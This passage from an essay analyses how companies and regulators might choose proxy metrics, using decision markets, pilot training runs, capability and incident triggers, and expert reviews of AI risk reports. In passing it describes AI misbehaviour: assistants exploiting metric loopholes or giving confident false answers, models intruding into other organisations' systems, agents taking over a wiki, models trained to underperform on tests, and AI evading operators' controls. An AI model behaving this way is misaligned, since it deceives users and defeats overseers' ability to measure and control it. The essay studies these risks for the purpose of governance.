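1. It writes down what it means by "helpful", appoints the expert panel and publishes the panel's marking standard.
2. It cuts the list of candidate metrics to three: user ratings (A), problems still solved after seven days (B) and hired graders' marks (C).
3. It fixes the starting model, the training method and the number of training steps, both for the pilots and for the large run that will produce the finished assistant. Each pilot uses 1 percent of the large run's computing power.
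4. It opens two contracts on each metric. One pays the panel's average score for the pilots trained on that metric. The other pays the finished assistant's score six months after release, and is void if the company trains that assistant on a different metric.
5. Nine small teams run one pilot each, and a draw assigns three teams to each metric. The company also sends customers to the nine pilot assistants at random.
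6. After four weeks, the panel marks 200 random conversations from each pilot without knowing which metric the team used. The company publishes the scores and settles the pilot contracts.
7. The company records which metric it would choose from the pilots alone. Trading on the large run continues for two more weeks, and the company makes its choice at an hour it has announced in advance.
8. It trains the finished assistant on the chosen metric. Six months after release, the panel marks 500 conversations, and the company settles the remaining bets.

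The draw in step 5 prevents the strongest teams from all picking the same metric. The record in step 7 takes no extra work and lets the company check later how often the market changed the company's choice of metric.

Suppose the large run costs $2 million, so each pilot costs $20,000. Three experts who each spend ten minutes on a conversation need a combined 100 hours for one pilot, which costs $10,000 at $100 an hour. The nine pilots then cost $270,000. If scores for single conversations have a standard deviation of 20 points, and two pilots trained on the same metric typically differ from their common average by 2 points, the measured difference between two metrics has a standard error of 2 points, well below the 5-point error assumed earlier for the price in a thin market. The pilots may also be cheaper, since a subsidy large enough to reward the discovery of a 5-point error could cost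 the company up to $415,000.

Pilots can also reveal failures that nobody would think to bet on. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents earned a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Training collapsed, even though the experimenters scaled this reward down to a tenth and checked each prediction against the next observation, so that the agents could not earn it by persuading a judge. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and rescales the differences between them. When all the attempts fail, the extra reward can be the only thing that differs between them, and rescaling makes it as powerful as the main reward.

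### What the market adds once the pilots exist

The pilot contracts add little to the choice of metric. The company runs every metric, so no bets are void and there is no selection bias, but it will know the scores within weeks anyway. The contracts are mainly useful as practice for traders. Inexperience may explain some of the pricing errors at Ford, and traders who have already settled one round of bets on the same panel should do better in the next. A company with experienced traders could skip the pilot contracts.

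The prices of contracts on the large run can reflect knowledge the pilots cannot produce about failures that appear only at a larger scale or after a longer time. An engineer may know that the finished assistant, unlike the pilot assistants, will be able to close customers' tickets, and that metric B counts a closed ticket as a solved problem. A support manager may remember that customers who received confident but false answers gave high ratings for a month, then complained when the next bill arrived. Both could profit by selling contracts on a metric that scored well in the pilots.

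The model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal way to see what such traders contribute. In it, a designer cannot write down the true reward and gives the AI system a proxy instead. The model assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment in which the system will act, so the designer's choice of proxy adds no information about the loopholes in that environment. Designers can relax this assumption by running pilots to observe a small version of the environment, or by using markets to pay people who know something about the full one.

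The company then has to decide how far a price should move it away from a pilot score. The formula for shrinking noisy prices helps here too, with the pilot score in place of the general average. The estimate is

pilot score + (price − pilot score) × T / (T + E),

where T is the variance of the difference between pilot scores and large-run scores, and E is the variance of the price errors. Let the price errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. The table compares a company whose large runs usually land about 6 points from the pilots with one whose large runs land about 2 points away.

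| Metric | Pilot score | Large-run price | Estimate if pilots miss by 6 points | Estimate if pilots miss by 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 64.1 | 68.6 |
| B | 68 | 71 | 69.8 | 68.4 |
| C | 67 | 66 | 66.4 | 66.9 |

The traders' doubts about user ratings change the choice from A to B only if pilots are a poor guide. This calculation treats the errors in the prices as independent of the errors in the pilots. If traders have already fully accounted for the pilot scores, the company should use the prices unadjusted, but it can't assume they have in a thin market.

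Nobody knows in general how well pilot results carry over to larger models. Gao and colleagues' extrapolation succeeded, but they warned that it might fail for more capable models. Similarly, the AI developer Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of the company's safety case that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Pilots can also make a metric look worse than it would be for a larger model. A small model may do badly on metric B because it cannot solve hard problems at all, while a large one would solve them honestly. A market can't remove this uncertainty if nobody has relevant evidence, and traders who have seen only the pilots will repeat what the pilots showed.

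Selection bias also remains possible, because bets on the large run settle only for the metric that the company adopts. Publishing the pilot scores and deciding at a fixed hour should keep the bias small. A lottery on an intermediate run would address it more thoroughly. The company could draw one of the three metrics at random, train an assistant on it with a tenth of the large run's computing power, and settle bets on that assistant's score. Each metric would have a one-in-three chance, so the subsidy would need to be only three times as large, and customers would never have to use a product chosen by lot. The intermediate run would cost $200,000 and would not reveal failures that appear only at full size.

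If the company wants to ask a capable AI model which metric to use and skip the other steps, it has reason to test the model's advice on metrics separately from its general ability. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested before could solve. Yet in an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which metrics of success to focus on. Newer models may do better.

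### Three triggers for stricter duties

A regulator also has to choose proxy metrics. It may want to impose stricter duties, such as outside testing and better security, on developers whose systems could do great harm. It can't observe a system's potential for harm, so it needs an observable trigger for those duties. The main candidates are the amount of computation used in training, the model's measured capabilities, and the number of reported incidents.

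Laws in force already use training computation as a metric. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The model's developer must assess and reduce those risks, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

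Developers can estimate computation before training starts, so this trigger works before any harm occurs. But computation is an indirect measure of danger, and the relationship between the two changes over time. Suppose better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and a developer could build it without reaching the European threshold. A developer can also stop training just below the threshold and improve the model by having it do more computation when people use it.

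Measured capabilities are closer to what the regulator cares about, but the measurements are getting worse as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR's 38 difficult software tasks were not enough to establish an upper bound on what Mythos 5 can do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the scores no longer distinguish one model from the next.

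METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model can complete about half the time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate moved by less than 10 percent. If a law's trigger were set at 40 hours, a model measured at 40 hours could, with such an error, really have a horizon of 17 or 92 hours. If horizons doubled every four months, the law would take effect almost five months too early or too late.

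A capability trigger also has to be public before anyone can bet on it, because traders can't forecast what a rule would do if they don't know what it measures. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of leading models but decided not to release it.

Reported incidents are evidence of actual trouble, but the count also depends on how hard a developer looks and how soon it reports what it finds. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company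 then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If a rule had imposed stricter duties after four incidents, Anthropic would have faced them in September but not in July, although only the search had changed.

A developer that searches less for incidents, or discloses them later, would do better under such a rule. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known for many months before anyone announced it that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki. A regulator could require searches of a standard size, but it would then have to inspect the searches as well as the incidents.

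| Trigger | When the regulator knows | How a developer could avoid it | What it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training ends | Train just below the line | Efficient but dangerous models |
| Measured capabilities | After testing | Withhold evidence, or train the model to do badly on the test | Abilities that no test covers |
| Reported incidents | After something goes wrong | Search less or report late | Dangers that have not yet caused an incident |

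### Why a market would struggle to choose a trigger

A legislature could compare the three triggers by opening a conditional market for each on whether a serious AI accident would happen within five years of its adoption. The markets could use the definition in California's law, which counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose the chance of such an accident is 2 percent a year under a computation trigger and 1 percent under a capability trigger. Over five years the chances are 9.6 and 4.9 percent, so contracts that pay $1 if an accident happens should trade at about 10 and 5 cents.

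They may not get prices close to those. Someone who thinks the 5-cent contract is overpriced can sell it, but she must set aside nearly a dollar for five years. If banks pay 4 percent interest, she would earn more by leaving the money in the bank unless the price were above 22 cents, and a buyer would too unless it were below 4 cents. Any price between 4 and 22 cents can therefore persist even if every trader knows the true chance. For the computation trigger the range is 8 to 26 cents, so the market could easily rank the more dangerous rule first. An exchange that paid interest on deposits would fix this part of the problem. Even then, prices this low would be in the range where markets tend to make their largest errors.

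Random choice can remove selection bias from the company's markets, but it is much harder to arrange for a law, because a legislature would have trouble defending safety rules chosen by lot. Without random choice, the prices would partly reflect why the legislature acted. Legislators tend to tighten rules after something has gone wrong, so traders may expect more accidents where a strict rule passes, even if the rule prevents some.

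A regulator could instead randomly assign half of the developers to each trigger. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between accident rates of 1 and 2 percent a year, it would need about 2,300 developer-years of observation under each trigger. With five developers in each group, that would take more than 450 years. Developers also copy one another's methods and suffer from one another's accidents, so the two groups would not stay separate.

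The people with the best information will often work for the firms that the rule would bind. These firms could trade to influence the choice, as the grading firm that wanted a contract could. They already try to shape the rules directly, and a firm that helps to write a trigger also has a reason to trade on it. For example, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress and that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better but defended its wider record, including its support for SB 53.

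A regulator that asked developers for their own risk estimates would tempt them to understate the risk, much as the prospect of approval leads AI agents to overstate their confidence. Lovén and colleagues, who proved the result about AI agents, also show that the number of observations needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting a 1-point exaggeration takes about a hundred times as many observations as detecting a 10-point one. When developers understate the risk of a rare accident, the error is likely to be only a small number of percentage points but to have large consequences.

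### Bets on catastrophe

Traders who correctly predict the worst outcomes might be unable to collect their winnings. A contract that pays $1 if AI causes human extinction is worthless to a buyer whatever the probability, because it pays nothing if humanity survives and she can't spend the money if it doesn't. Anyone sure to be paid before then can profit from selling the contract without risk. Its price should therefore be close to zero, and a regulator who read that price as a forecast would conclude that the risk was negligible.

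Less severe disasters distort the price less. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe after which exchanges still work and another 2 percent chance of one after which they don't. Buyers value a payout only if money is still useful, so they will pay about 2 cents for a contract that pays $1 after any catastrophe, even though the true chance is 4 percent. This distortion matters most when comparing rules, because a trigger that prevented only the first kind of catastrophe would look almost perfect.

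Bettors can get around this by paying the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Yudkowsky could spend the money while it still had value. At an interest rate of 2 percent above inflation, accepting such a deal makes financial sense only for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe above about 35 percent. If the repayment were $140, that threshold would be about 8 percent.

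The arrangement is a loan, so the lender has to trust the pessimist to repay it after years of expecting not to have to. This works between two people with reputations to protect and $100 at stake. An exchange would have to demand collateral, which the pessimist couldn't spend, and that brings back the original problem. Nobody seems to have found a way to run such bets between strangers on a useful scale.

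A regulator could settle the bets using milder events that tend to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system evading its operator's controls for more than a day. These happen often enough to pay traders, but their value depends on how they are related to the catastrophe, which the regulator has to assume because there is no record of past catastrophes to check. A rule chosen to reduce these events might also lead developers to prevent them without reducing the underlying danger. The remaining option is to ask experts how large the risk is and settle the bets by their answers, as the company does with its panel.

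### An expert review of a "low" risk

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* of August 2026 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. The argument rests on a series of linked claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from such misalignment if it existed.

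In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

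Suppose traders had bet on whether METR would confirm Anthropic's rating. "Confirm" could reasonably mean either that METR agrees that the risk was low or that METR finds that the report establishes a low risk. A contract that specified the first meaning would have paid out, while one that specified the second would not. If a regulator had written only "confirm" into the contract, it would have faced a dispute between traders who had bet on opposite outcomes.

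METR's other reviews follow the same pattern. In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk from automated research was very low. But it relied on evidence that had appeared since the report, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. One of its objections was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. A bet that METR would agree with the overall conclusion would have paid out all three times, but a regulator would not have learned from it about the weaknesses METR found.

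The reviewers' access also varied. They described the October review as relatively lightweight, and it drew only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but removed nothing. For a larger study in November, METR saw extensive internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. If such a review settled a market, the losing traders could not check whether the reviewers were right, and the company under review would control part of what everyone else saw.

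Ratings can also change after the bets have settled. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that one of the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous requests had had a gap for eleven months. Anyone who had won a bet on the earlier rating would have been paid for predicting an assessment that turned out to be wrong.

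Waiting for events will not settle the matter either, because a person who thinks the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent and a person who thinks it is 5 percent both expect a year without one. It would take about 60 such years for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1, and by then the models would have changed completely. The word "low" is also compatible with a wide range of numbers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who helped to write one of METR's investigations, writes that claims across the industry about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks outsiders should concentrate on producing more evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

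A regulator could make better use of bets by asking narrower questions. For example, it could have an outside team secretly instruct 200 agents inside a company to attempt a forbidden action, and open a market on the share that the company's monitoring catches. The market would settle within weeks, and every trader would know what the number meant. It would help the regulator decide which developers to inspect first. Someone would still have to judge how a catch rate of 85 percent relates to the risk of a catastrophe.

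### Other ways to choose

The company and the regulator have alternatives to a market. The table applies these alternatives to the support assistant. Some of the costs come from earlier examples, and the rest are invented.

| Method | Cost | Time before the choice | Evidence about causes | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision market alone | Up to $103,000 to reward finding a 10-point error | A few weeks | Sound if the choice is random or reveals nothing new | Push the prices |
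| Nine pilot runs | $270,000 | About two months | Strong at the size tested | Work harder on a favoured metric's pilots |
| Five experts who study the metrics for two weeks | $40,000 | Two weeks | Rests on their judgement | Control what the experts see |
| Forecasting tournament | $20,000 in prizes | A few weeks | Same limits as the market | Exaggerate to win a prize |
| All three metrics at once | The cost of collecting all three | None | None without a pilot | Find a weakness that the metrics share |

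Direct experiments give the best evidence about causes, and the company can afford them because a pilot costs 1 percent as much as a large run. The regulator usually can't run such an experiment, but it can test parts of a rule, such as whether surprise inspections find more problems than scheduled ones, because inspections are frequent and it can assign them at random.

Experts are cheaper than a prediction market and can explain their reasoning, while a market produces only a price. But experts are not always fast. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The work started in February and covered a period of four weeks, and METR published the report in May. That is quick for legislation but slow for a developer that releases a model every few months. Experts also depend on the developer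 for access, and their judgement about a new metric may be no better than that of the engineers who would otherwise trade in the market.

In a forecasting tournament, participants submit probabilities and the organiser scores them later. Participants don't stake money, so a junior engineer can have as much influence as a rich one, and there is no price to manipulate. The organiser can give more weight to people with good records. In the trials with chemists and social scientists, simple averages of people's estimates did about as well as market prices. For a dozen experts, a tournament therefore looks like a better first choice than an exchange. Tournaments share the markets' difficulty with options that the company rejects, since nobody can score those forecasts. A single large prize for the winner also encourages people to report more extreme probabilities than they believe, but paying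 everyone by a strictly proper scoring rule avoids this.

Using several metrics at once might avoid the need to choose one. METR based its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 partly on 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and it also ran a few tests of its own. If a company trains on several metrics, how it combines them matters as much as which ones it uses. Suppose an honest answer scores 65 on each of the three metrics, while an answer that exploits a loophole scores 100 on B and 50 on the other two. The averages are 65 and 66.7, so training on the average rewards the loophole. Training on the lowest score would favour the honest answer by 65 to 50.

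The lowest score also has weaknesses. It doesn't reflect improvements on the other two metrics, and if one metric is very noisy, training will mostly respond to that noise. It also gives no protection against a flaw that all three metrics share. An assistant that confidently tells customers a problem is their own fault could score well with users, with graders and on the seven-day measure, if the customers believe it and the graders can't check. The company should therefore include the combined metric in the pilots as a fourth candidate.

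Regulators combine measures too. California imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with both a large training run and high revenue, while the European Commission can designate a model below its computation threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users. Suppose each of three triggers misses 30 percent of dangerous developers and wrongly catches 10 percent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A rule that needs only one trigger misses just 3 percent of the dangerous developers but catches 27 percent of the harmless ones. A rule that requires all three catches almost no harmless developers but misses 66 percent of the dangerous ones. Real errors will overlap, because a developer that hides its capabilities will probably also report incidents late, so the one-trigger rule would miss more than 3 percent. The legislature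 would have to make a value judgment about how many harmless developers it is worth burdening to catch one more dangerous one before any forecast could help it choose a rule.
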